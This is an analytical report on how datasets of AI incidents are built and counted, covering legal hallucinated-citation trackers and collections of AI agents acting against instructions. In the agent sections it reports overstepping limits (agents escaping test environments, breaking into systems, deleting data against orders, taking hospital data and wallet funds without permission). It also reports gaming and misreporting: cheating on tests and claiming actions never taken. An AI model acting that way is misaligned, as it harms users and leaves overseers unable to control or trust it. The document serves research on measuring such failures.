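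Decisions can also take months to reach a database. According to Robert, Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and, by late November, 117 in the fourth, for a total of 1,390. If these are dates of decision, the other 944 cases in the database are from before 2026. But it had only 712 cases in late December 2025, so about 230 of the older decisions, a quarter of them, must have entered later. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too, so some of the apparent decline may disappear.

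### How the inclusion rule changes the count

Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator in Toronto, started with false citations rather than AI use. He and his collaborators searched public Canadian decisions for phrases that judges use when they can't verify a case, and for discussions of AI. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports 111 decisions from 42 courts and tribunals between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026. In 82, the court found or presumed that AI had generated the false cases. The other 29 decisions did not settle where the false cases came from.

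A database that requires a finding or presumption of AI use would therefore contain 82 Canadian decisions, and one that accepts any fictitious case would contain 111, or 35% more. Neither figure is an exact count of AI cases. People misremembered and mistyped citations before chatbots existed, so some of the 29 extra decisions may have nothing to do with AI. Judges who presumed AI use from the look of a citation may also have been wrong in some of the 82.

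The count also depends on whether the unit is a decision or a citation. Judges flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in the 111 decisions, but 54 of the decisions did not identify the citations. If the total includes none from those 54, the other 57 averaged 3.7 each, which would mean about 410 across all 111. If the total includes one from each of the 54, the estimate is about 305. Both estimates assume that the decisions that identify the citations involve about as many non-existent cases as those that do not, which may be wrong if judges tend to list them only when there are few.

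In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee uses a wider rule for which cases to include. His collection reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors with related false citations. Some entries may also concern the same judgment.

The totals differ even for one country at one time. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's count of American cases with the number of decisions that carried warnings on Westlaw and on its main competitor, Lexis.

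| Source | Federal | State and territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three sources nearly agree on federal courts, where Charlotin's figure is about 12% above Westlaw's. For state courts, Charlotin's figure is more than twice Westlaw's. The result of comparing federal and state courts could therefore depend more on the choice of source than on what happened in the courts.

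### State v. Smith

On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided State v. Smith, a criminal appeal in which the brief cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted this and could not explain it, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes the opinion as removing the citations and the arguments attached to them and referring the lawyer to the court's disciplinary counsel, without determining where the citations came from.

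The LLM Production Incident Tracker, run by the company Axis Intelligence, included the case among its 48 incidents, even though its published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing where they came from. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed the AI system as "generative AI".

| Collection | Rule about AI | Would State v. Smith count? |
|---|---|---|
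| Axis Intelligence | The source must establish AI's role | No, but the tracker listed it |
| Charlotin | The court finds or implies AI use, with some exceptions | Only if Charlotin makes an exception |
| Macintosh Zheng | Any fictitious case, with AI use noted separately | Yes, as a case of unsettled origin, if it were Canadian |
| Lee | Confirmed, suspected or disputed | Probably, if it were British |

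Axis Intelligence screens documents with a text-matching rule and a model that must provide an exact quotation from the document. Editors can also enter records themselves, and Newsroom America could not establish how the case was added. Requiring an exact quotation would not have prevented the mistake, because "No generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section is a real quotation about AI that supports the opposite classification. A better check would give a second reader only the quotation and the inclusion rule, then ask whether the quotation satisfies the rule.

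The denial also doesn't prove that nobody used AI. The same court had heard a similar denial earlier in the year, in Prososki v. Regan. At a hearing in February, a justice asked the lawyer Greg Lake whether he had used AI for a brief full of false citations, and he said no. According to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*, he admitted days later that he had. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports that the court's March opinion called the brief "potentially AI-generated". Another tracker's entry, Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, records the denial in its field for the AI tool. Coding Lake's denial as "no AI" would have been wrong, but a builder who ignores denials altogether may have miscoded State v. Smith. Both cases belong under "disputed", with a dated note if the lawyer later changes the story.

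### Who files invented citations

In all three countries, most of the recorded cases involve people who represent themselves.

| Collection | Cases | People without lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, US cases to October 2025, as Pfefferkorn counted them | 274 | 58% |
| Charlotin, US cases to June 2026 | 1,058 | About 60% |
| Lee, UK | 100 | 64% |
| Macintosh Zheng, Canada | 111 | 78% |

The rows are not quite comparable. Lee's 64% includes companies without a lawyer and lawyers representing themselves, and he puts 18% of his entries in a mixed or unclear category. Pfefferkorn's total includes only lawyers, paralegals and people without lawyers.

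Pfefferkorn found 129 law firms and government offices behind the 114 cases left after removing errors, and most were small practices. Half were solo practitioners and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The false citations came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 cases named an AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

Solo practitioners have no junior colleague to check citations, and many cannot afford the best research tools, so they may well make more of these errors. But the data don't show how much more often they make them. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many documents small and large firms file, and preferably how many of those involved AI. The choice of categories also affects which firms appear in the data. Pfefferkorn left out entries that Charlotin had tagged "Expert", which excluded Concord v. Anthropic.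 In that case, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database, the very large firm Latham & Watkins took responsibility for an incorrect footnote in an expert's report. Five lawyers account for 12 of the 114 cases, so the number of lawyers is smaller than the number of cases suggests.

Detection can also change each group's share of the cases. Suppose law firms and people without lawyers each file 1,000 documents with invented citations. If judges discuss 20% of the documents from firms and 30% of those from people without lawyers, the database will have 200 cases from firms and 300 from people without lawyers. This 60/40 split is much like the American one, although both groups made the same number of errors.

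Nobody knows the real detection rates, and there are reasons to expect bias in both directions. A large firm can catch an invented case before filing, or correct it so quickly that the judge never writes about it. But opposing lawyers have a financial reason to look for false citations, because courts now sometimes make the side that filed them pay for the time spent exposing them. That incentive is probably stronger against a law firm than against somebody who can't afford a lawyer. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person able to check.

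These shares could help explain why counts fell in 2026. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that hallucination rates in legal work are probably not improving for free and low-cost models, which many people without lawyers presumably use. Both could be right if lawyers are moving to better tools. In that case, the share of cases involving people without lawyers should rise. That share barely changed between October 2025 and June 2026, but most of the reported decline came later.

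### Checking every reference instead

Charlotin and Macintosh Zheng disagree about how serious the problem is. Macintosh Zheng calls it systemic in Canada, based on 111 decisions. Charlotin, who has collected 2,334 cases, told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Both have developed citation checkers, so a commercial interest doesn't explain the difference. Neither has a count of how many filings used AI. The 2,334 cases would be alarming if they came from a few thousand such filings, but not if they came from tens of millions.

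Researchers can measure how common invented references are by choosing a fixed set of documents and checking every reference in it. Research papers suit this well because they are public and have reference lists that software can extract. A study might take every paper accepted at one conference, search for each reference in several bibliographic indexes, and have a person look for any that the software cannot find. Dividing the number of invented references by the number checked gives a rate that doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

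The difficult part is avoiding false alarms. Imagine 5,000 papers with 40 references each, or 200,000 in all, of which 200 (0.1%) are invented. A checker that finds 90% of the invented references and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones would produce:

invented references flagged = 0.90 × 200 = 180

real references flagged = 0.02 × 199,800 = 3,996

Only 180 of the 4,176 flagged references, about 4%, are invented. Reporting every flag as a hallucination would give a rate of 2.1%, more than 20 times the true one. Real references can fail to match because, for example, a title is misspelt, the index doesn't cover a book, or a preprint was retitled before publication. Someone therefore has to check the flagged references by hand. A random sample of 400 would contain about 17 invented ones, which is enough to show the scale of the problem but not to compare research fields.

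The checker can also miss fabrications that involve real sources. According to UNC Law Library, Lexis plans to distinguish a wholly fictional citation from a fake case name attached to a real citation, a fake quotation from a real case, and a false account of what a real case decided. The same types can occur in papers. A checker that only tests whether a reference exists will catch wholly invented references but miss false quotations and summaries. To measure how many fakes it misses, researchers can plant known examples of each type and count how many it finds.

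Even a confirmed non-existent reference does not prove AI use, because authors also copy each other's mistakes. Researchers can estimate this background by running the same check on papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and comparing the rates. They should also report the share of papers affected. In the example, the 200 made-up references could be spread over 200 papers or concentrated in 20 careless ones, which would be a very different problem. The result would still measure errors rather than harm, because the check does not show whether a false reference misled a reader.

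Controlled tests of AI tools also yield error rates. Magesh and colleagues put legal questions to research products whose makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations. According to UNC Law Library, *Hallucination-Free* (2025) found that these products hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers chose the questions, so they knew how many answers to check. But these rates don't measure how often court filings contain hallucinations, because lawyers ask different questions and catch some of the errors. The products have also changed since the test.

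The same approach could work for courts. A researcher could draw a random sample of filings, check every citation and see whether small firms really file more false ones, without relying on opponents or judges to notice. The main obstacle is access to court opinions. Princeton CITP argues that courts should consider making all their opinions free to access, because software and people without lawyers can't verify a case they can't open. A researcher could also mistake a paywalled case for an invented one.

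### Fields with no published decision

Medicine usually has no equivalent of the judge's written decision. Suppose software that drafts doctors' notes adds an allergy the patient never mentioned. The note is confidential, the patient may never read it, and a doctor who spots the error can simply correct it. If nobody spots it and another doctor later avoids the right drug, the allergy in the chart will make that choice look reasonable. Such a case will probably reach a public collection only through a lawsuit, a regulator or a journalist, so finding few medical cases in the AIID or AIM is not evidence that the errors are rare.

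Hospitals could instead compare a random sample of AI-drafted notes with recordings of the consultations, with the patients' consent. They could then estimate how often the notes contain errors and, by following the patients' later care, how often anyone acted on one. This work is expensive. The records would also have to stay private, so outsiders would depend on the hospitals to publish their sampling methods and results, including unfavourable ones.

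Other professions, such as consulting, fall between law and medicine. Governments often publish the reports they commission from consultants, so anyone can check the references in them. A consultant's advice to a private company normally stays with the client, who may prefer a quiet refund to a public complaint.

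## Collecting cases of AI agents acting against instructions

When an AI agent deletes the wrong folder, often only the user knows. The evidence is a log on one computer, the user may restore the folder from a backup the same day, and nobody has a reason to tell a journalist. If an agent falsely reports that it ran a test, even the user may not find out.

The press covers the largest cases. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in AIM, records that OpenAI found its agents had left their test environments and broken into systems at companies including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smaller cases mostly go unrecorded. *Scheming in the wild*, the study whose 698 cases became a single AIM entry, found that the AIID held only a small fraction of them. Its researchers argue that reporters favour stories that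 are new, emotional or involve measurable harm such as a death, and most agent failures have none of these qualities.

Dataset builders therefore turn to users' posts, security advisories and developers' own disclosures. A user can describe what an agent did on their machine, but usually can't tell why. A security advisory describes a weakness in a product, often before anyone has exploited it. Developers have the best evidence, because they may hold complete logs, including the model's written reasoning before it acts, but they also decide how much of it to make public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a test at OpenAI in which an agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping some of the checks.

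### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

*Scheming in the wild* defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's users or developers want. Its count covers a broader set of "scheming-related" incidents, in which an agent may have acted against someone's intentions without hiding it, or hidden something without pursuing a different goal.

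The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted images because users often post screenshots of what an agent did. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9.

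| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept by the first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after merging | 698 | 78% |

The 183,420 posts are best understood as the material that the second model searched. The paper's abstract calls them "transcripts", but many are probably jokes, complaints or screenshots of something else.

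Merging posts about the same event matters a great deal for this material. In one case, an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox despite repeated orders to stop. That event accounts for 112 of the 895 posts but counts as one incident.

Some incidents were still counted more than once. The automatic steps had grouped five posts about Replit, a coding platform, and the researchers split them into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, two of the posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. The group should have added two incidents, with the round-up flagged as a composite story. The deleted database also appears to be one that *The Agent Incident Registry* dates to July 2025, three months before the study's collection period began. Three extra incidents hardly change a total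 of 698, but the researchers checked only groups of three or more posts by hand, so similar errors may remain in the smaller groups.

### The validation and the cut-off

To test the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts under the same rules as the model. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which a disagreement counts by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. The researchers then combined the experts' scores into a consensus, usually by averaging them, and compared it with the scores of nine language models. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus most closely, with a kappa of 0.77, and was also the most consistent when it scored the same posts three times.

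The model's higher figure does not show that it scores better than an expert. Averaging two people's scores cancels out some of their quirks, so a good scorer will usually agree more closely with the average than with either person. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to pick the best of nine models, which probably raised the winner's figure slightly.

A larger problem is that relevant posts were far more common in the test than in the real data. The researchers chose the 52 test posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, but only one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one irrelevant post in 400, about 460 of the 895 posts, or half, would be false positives. A test on 52 posts can't detect such a low error rate. People who could not see the model's scores could score a random sample of perhaps 200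 of the 895, which would show roughly how many are relevant.

Weighted kappa also treats a one-point disagreement as minor, but here one point can decide whether an incident exists. Most of the incidents sit exactly on the threshold:

| Score | Incidents with this score | Total if this were the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 698 |
| 6 | 152 | 182 |
| 7 | 29 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

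Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 would remove 74% of the incidents. Under the scoring rules, a post scores 5 if it has clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and innocent explanations are less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is fairly minor, or its credibility is in some doubt. A 6 requires strong, credible evidence, though the behaviour may still be limited.

The figure of 182 may be too low, because the model was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Some posts scored 5 may deserve a 6, and some scored 4 may describe genuine incidents. Anyone citing the study should give both figures and explain the cut-offs.

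The one incident that scored 8 began when an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The journalist Satyen Bordoloi, in an opinion piece on the study, objects that the agent's human operator might have ordered this. The researchers had looked into this possibility. The operator later published the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. That makes a direct order less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the operator could have given other instructions and not published them.

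### The rise from 65 to 319 a month

The study found 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. A rise this large is very unlikely to be chance, but it is harder to work out what increased.

The researchers first checked whether people were simply talking more about the subject. Posts that passed the first screen grew 1.7 times, from about 31,000 to 53,000, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3 times. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, there would have been about 111 in the last period, so more discussion explains only a small part of the increase.

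This does not show that agents became more disobedient. If the number of people using coding agents had grown fivefold over the winter while general discussion of AI grew 1.7 times, the study would have found roughly the same pattern even if each agent behaved as before. New products came out throughout the period, including several coding models and, in November 2025, OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. These products may also have given agents access to email accounts and live databases, where mistakes are more serious and more likely to prompt a post. The researchers list more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' behaviour as possible causes, and say their method can't separate them. Doing so would require data on how much people used the agents.

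A famous case can also encourage other users to post their own. Merging combines the 112 posts about the deleted emails into one incident, but it leaves separate the posts by people who read about that case and then described similar incidents of their own.

According to the scoring model's instructions, scores of 7 to 9 should, taken together over time, reliably indicate trends, but the published trend uses scores of 5 and above. A cut-off of 7 would leave only 30 incidents over five months, probably too few to measure growth precisely. A cut-off of 6 would leave enough to show whether better-documented cases rose as quickly.

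### Fakes and misread errors

Anyone can edit a screenshot, and a dramatic story about a rebellious AI attracts attention, so some reports may be fabricated. The researchers tried to limit this problem by having the model mark down jokes, advertising and implausible evidence. They also note that links to a chat on the developer's own site can't be doctored. But only some products offer these links, and most agents that work on a user's files leave nothing comparable.

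The researchers acknowledge that some fakes probably remain. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but regulators can use clusters of similar ones to decide where to look. Data on AI agents can likewise help researchers spot new kinds of failure, but it is less suited to counting them because every false report raises the total. For prominently featured cases, dataset builders can ask the person who posted for the full log.

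Honest users can also misread what happened. One agent in the dataset wiped an entire drive after its user asked it to clear a cache, but it may have run an ordinary command on the wrong location. The researchers concede that this problem is worst for the most harmful cases. Deleted databases, a crash in the price of a cryptocurrency and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business may be better explained by poor understanding than by a hidden goal. The researchers also advise caution when the evidence for an incident is mainly a model's written reasoning, because that text does not always reflect what produced the behaviour.

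### The word "scheming"

Bordoloi mainly objects that "scheming" implies a self that wants something and plans to get it, when the agent may have misunderstood an instruction or lost track of the conversation. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues had raised a similar concern before the study in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. Those attempts caused great excitement but failed, partly because researchers never settled what would count as evidence. Summerfield and colleagues urge researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and avoid unwarranted language about mental states.

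*Scheming in the wild* cites this critique and answers part of it. Its cases come from ordinary use, so nobody designed the situation to provoke bad behaviour. But a post on X is still an anecdote, and the study has no control group. The researchers defend their use of the word "scheming" by saying that they call the broader set of cases "scheming-related" and treat doubtful cases as ordinary error by default. They also admit that the line between an agent that follows instructions badly and one that pursues different goals is "inherently blurred".

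The broader label is still easy to misunderstand, since most people will remember "698 cases of scheming". *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a blog post that called for this kind of research, proposed a narrower rule that excludes open disobedience because it isn't covert. An agent that openly ignores an order to stop would count under the study's label but not under this rule. The study's model recorded misalignment and covertness in separate fields, so researchers could separately count the incidents that have both. Researchers building a new dataset could use a plain label such as "acted against instructions" and let readers judge the motives.

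Bordoloi also divides the 698 incidents by the 183,420 screened posts and wrongly concludes that AI shows no scheming more than 99% of the time. The screened posts are not a sample of conversations with AI. Many describe no AI behaviour at all, while millions of uneventful sessions never led to a post. The percentage depends on how strictly the posts were scored and doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. He suggests examining a random sample of ordinary chats instead, which is a good way to estimate a rate. But if serious cases are rare, the 100 users he proposes could easily produce none.

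### The Agent Incident Registry

The X study depends on users, whereas *The Agent Incident Registry* draws heavily on security research. A search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press, found 602 candidates disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Another 52 leads without a usable source were quarantined.

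The registry's makers work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. Such a company benefits if agents look dangerous, and a registry that names vendors may embarrass its competitors or customers. The makers plan a process for requesting corrections that is independent of the company, but it was not yet running when they froze the data.

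In 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, a real party suffered harm. It would be easy to read this as "38% of agent incidents cause harm". The breakdown by how each case became public shows why that is wrong:

| How the case became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor or disclosed by it | 199 | 2 |
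| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realized harm occurred in 179 of the 202 field events and failures in the first two rows (89%), but in only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations in the other two (2%). The categories themselves largely explain this difference, because people usually notice a failure because it hurt someone, while a researcher who reports a weakness is trying to get it fixed before it hurts anyone. One of the five exceptions is a demonstration in which researchers' code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

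The overall 38% therefore depends on how many records of each kind the makers found. If they had found another 285 disclosures and demonstrations, including 5 more cases of harm, the share would be 189 of 772, or 24%, even if agents' behavior had not changed. Someone who collected only news stories could get a figure close to 90%.

A single prolific source can have a similar effect. The registry's main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involve realized harm. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realized harm. Leaving out that site raises the share with realized harm to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

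### The misleading link with autonomy

In the same 336 records, the share with realized harm seems to rise with an agent's independence. It is 8% for assistants and for agents that need approval before important steps, 24% for semi-autonomous agents, and 54% for fully autonomous ones. That looks like evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Separating the records by how they became public changes the picture:

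| Level of autonomy | Field events and failures with harm | Disclosures and demonstrations with harm | All records with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% |
| Needs approval | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 54% |

At every level of autonomy, the share of records that involve harm is high among field events and failures and close to zero among disclosures and demonstrations. The levels differ mainly in their mix of these record types. Field events and failures make up more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those on assistants, perhaps because security researchers have spent more time testing assistants.

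The makers checked this with *direct standardization*. For each level of autonomy, they took the share of records with harm in each of the four kinds of record, then calculated what the overall share would be if every level had the same mix of kinds. Using the full catalogue of 487 records, the results are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so most of the pattern disappears. These figures are rough, and the second is based on only a handful of real-world cases of agents that needed approval. Autonomy may well increase the risk of harm, but to find out, researchers would have to compare similar agents doing similar work with and without human approval.

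### What a test suite leaves out

The registry is more useful for checking whether safety tests cover the kinds of failure that happen. Its makers tried this on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases.

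The registry's makers mapped InjecAgent's cases to three of their 12 types of system: office assistants and browser agents, with 434 cases each, and coding agents, with 186. More importantly, every InjecAgent case has an attacker, so an agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete its user's database when nobody is attacking it. The registry has 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused harm, such as agents that ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to.

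InjecAgent was designed only to test attacks, and this is no criticism of it for that purpose. The figure of three out of 12 also depends on judgement, because the makers had to decide which real products the tests' generic framework resembled. The finding about attackers is firmer, since anyone can confirm it from the design of the tests. That finding gives developers a reason to add tests in which the instructions are unclear, a tool fails halfway through or the agent has more permissions than it needs.

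Developers can't use the registry to decide how much weight to give each kind of test, because the number of records reflects what people disclosed. The registry also has little information on which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish how the controls performed, and cases where a safeguard stopped the agent seldom become public.

### METR's list

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and relies mostly on material from inside AI companies. METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, lists 44 incidents in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from its own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

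METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) scores each incident on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and *deception* is what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence. An agent that openly uses a system it has no permission to use would score high on overreach and low on deception. Using two scales avoids the argument over what counts as scheming, because readers can see which part of the definition each case meets. Of the 44 incidents, 25 have elements of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs.

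That last result is only partly reassuring, because an agent that erased its logs would be less likely to end up on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

The list is also a poor basis for comparing companies. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's prominence therefore reflects how much it publishes more than how its models behave, and counting the cases against it would penalize disclosure. METR's own 18 cases are only the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts to cheat on its tests.

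### Failures that Reddit users describe

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary failures in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find those describing an agent that had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. The model found 4,367 such posts describing 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. The most common failure was continuing to run without making progress (15%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13%) and departing from the expected course of the work (12%). In another 10%, the agent reported actions it had never taken.

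In a check of 95 posts, the model had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66. The researchers had set it to favour precision, so they expected it to miss some failures. Its recall across all posts is probably lower than 0.66, because the model had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts. Only the other 25 were a random sample, so the check underrepresented the failures the model missed.

The study's most useful result for dataset builders is that the ranking of failure categories on Reddit had almost no correlation with their ranking in a survey of 73 experienced users (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Each user read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. For example, excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it said they had experienced it. People seem to post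 about failures that lose them time or money and tolerate the rest.

The survey does not measure frequency precisely either, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and having experienced a failure once is different from experiencing it often. But it supports Mittal and colleagues' use of Reddit to find out what kinds of failure exist. The surveyed users also expected the most serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be among the hardest to notice. If they are right, any collection of users' posts, including the one from X, will tend to miss the most serious cases.

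### OpenAI's published cases

Developers can find failures that users would never notice, but until recently they had no common rules for disclosing them. In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI had known about the episode but had not made it public.

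OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, was that AI developers lacked a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that does not look like a traditional security incident. Existing rules did leave a gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly count as either. The case is also hard to count in a dataset, because it could be one incident, 17,000 posts or, if nobody was harmed, no incident.

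OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six reports, set out what the company would disclose. By mid-October, its disclosure page had 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

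These reports include details that users' posts could not, such as the model's written doubts about whether it was allowed to act. Cases can surface months after they happen. All four cases that OpenAI added in October happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but the apparent fall over the summer may shrink as more cases from later months come to light, as with recent court decisions. Better detection could also raise later counts, as it can with account bans, because OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training.

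The company still chooses what to publish, and Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers doubt that a voluntary framework is enough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's alternative, in which companies would track agent incidents systematically and independent researchers with access to the models and training data would lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

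| Collection | Main source | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scheming in the wild* | Posts on X | Incidents | 698 |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | Security research, databases, press | Events, campaigns and weaknesses | 487 |
| Mittal and colleagues | Posts on Reddit | Failures described in posts | 6,623 |
| METR | Its own tests and developers' documents | Selected incidents | 44 |
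| OpenAI | Its own investigations | Cases it chose to publish | 19 |

The collections' sizes can't be added together because their units differ and some events, probably including the deletion of the Replit database, appear in more than one collection. The collections also treat tests differently, since the X study excludes experiments while METR includes its own. In OpenAI's hospital case, a model that its developer was still testing took data from a real website, so a simple label of "test" or "real use" isn't enough. Dataset builders should record separately where the agent was running and who was affected.

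### The privacy of people who post

Someone who posts a screenshot of a misbehaving agent may also reveal their employer, a customer's name, a password or the contents of a private file. *Scheming in the wild* argues that users share such posts publicly to warn their peers. The research team removed usernames, display names and account numbers before anyone reviewed the posts, and used only language models whose providers do not keep the material for training.

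But the paper links to each of its example posts, so any reader can find out who wrote them. The links let others check the evidence, which matters because screenshots are easy to fake. They also attach a person's name to a story about a serious mistake at work, in a study that person may never have heard of and did not agree to join just by posting in public.

Mittal and colleagues went further by paraphrasing users' words, which makes the original posts harder to find with a search engine. Readers then can't check whether the paraphrase is fair, but a restricted file can hold the links and original wording for reviewers, as with misuse cases. Builders should also ask permission before featuring anyone's case. They should check screenshots separately for other people's details, because removing the username from a post doesn't remove the names in its image.

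Users also delete posts, sometimes because they realise how much they revealed. Mittal and colleagues removed deleted content before their analysis, but users can also delete a post after a dataset is published, and a fixed snapshot will still contain it. One solution is to publish only the labels and a short description in the snapshot. The builder can then delete the original text from the restricted file on request without changing the count.

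## Labelling the records and checking the labels

Almost every statistic from an incident dataset is a count of labels, such as the type of harm, its cause or the people it affected. Coders assign these labels using a *codebook*, written rules that define each label and explain what to do in close cases.

### Where a codebook comes from

Builders can borrow categories from an existing classification or develop them from the cases. Allmendinger and colleagues, who matched incidents to companies' filings, used 24 types of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Borrowed categories make results easier to compare with other people's, and in this study they also had to work for both news reports and financial filings. But some cases fit badly. One of the 24 types, "lack of capability or robustness", covers both Tesla cars that crash and Tesla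 factory robots that do poor work.

Annotators developed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy from the incidents themselves. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes how they read the reports on an incident, mark the relevant passages and create a new label if no existing one fits. Labels made this way fit the material closely, but the work is slow. Each incident took 20 to 30 minutes while annotators were still creating labels, and three to five minutes if suitable labels already existed. Annotators may also need to relabel early records when a later label suits them better.

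Li and colleagues combined the two methods in their study of 499 generative AI incidents. They merged two published lists of harms and revised the result as they read the cases. For causes, they started with a taxonomy of engineering failures, but many incidents came from how people used the systems, so they added causes of that kind. The final lists had 41 harms and 14 causes. Most dataset builders should probably combine the methods too, and record every change so that others can still compare results.

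A small pilot can show where the labelling rules are unclear. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports a pilot in which three of a taxonomy's creators used it to tag five AI security incidents. Their tags overlapped by 0.71 on average, where 1 would mean identical sets of tags. They disagreed most about harm, which two of them knew much less about than the third, and concluded that coders needed written guidelines. ChatGPT's tags overlapped with theirs by only about 0.55, although today's models are much better.

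### One incident under three schemes

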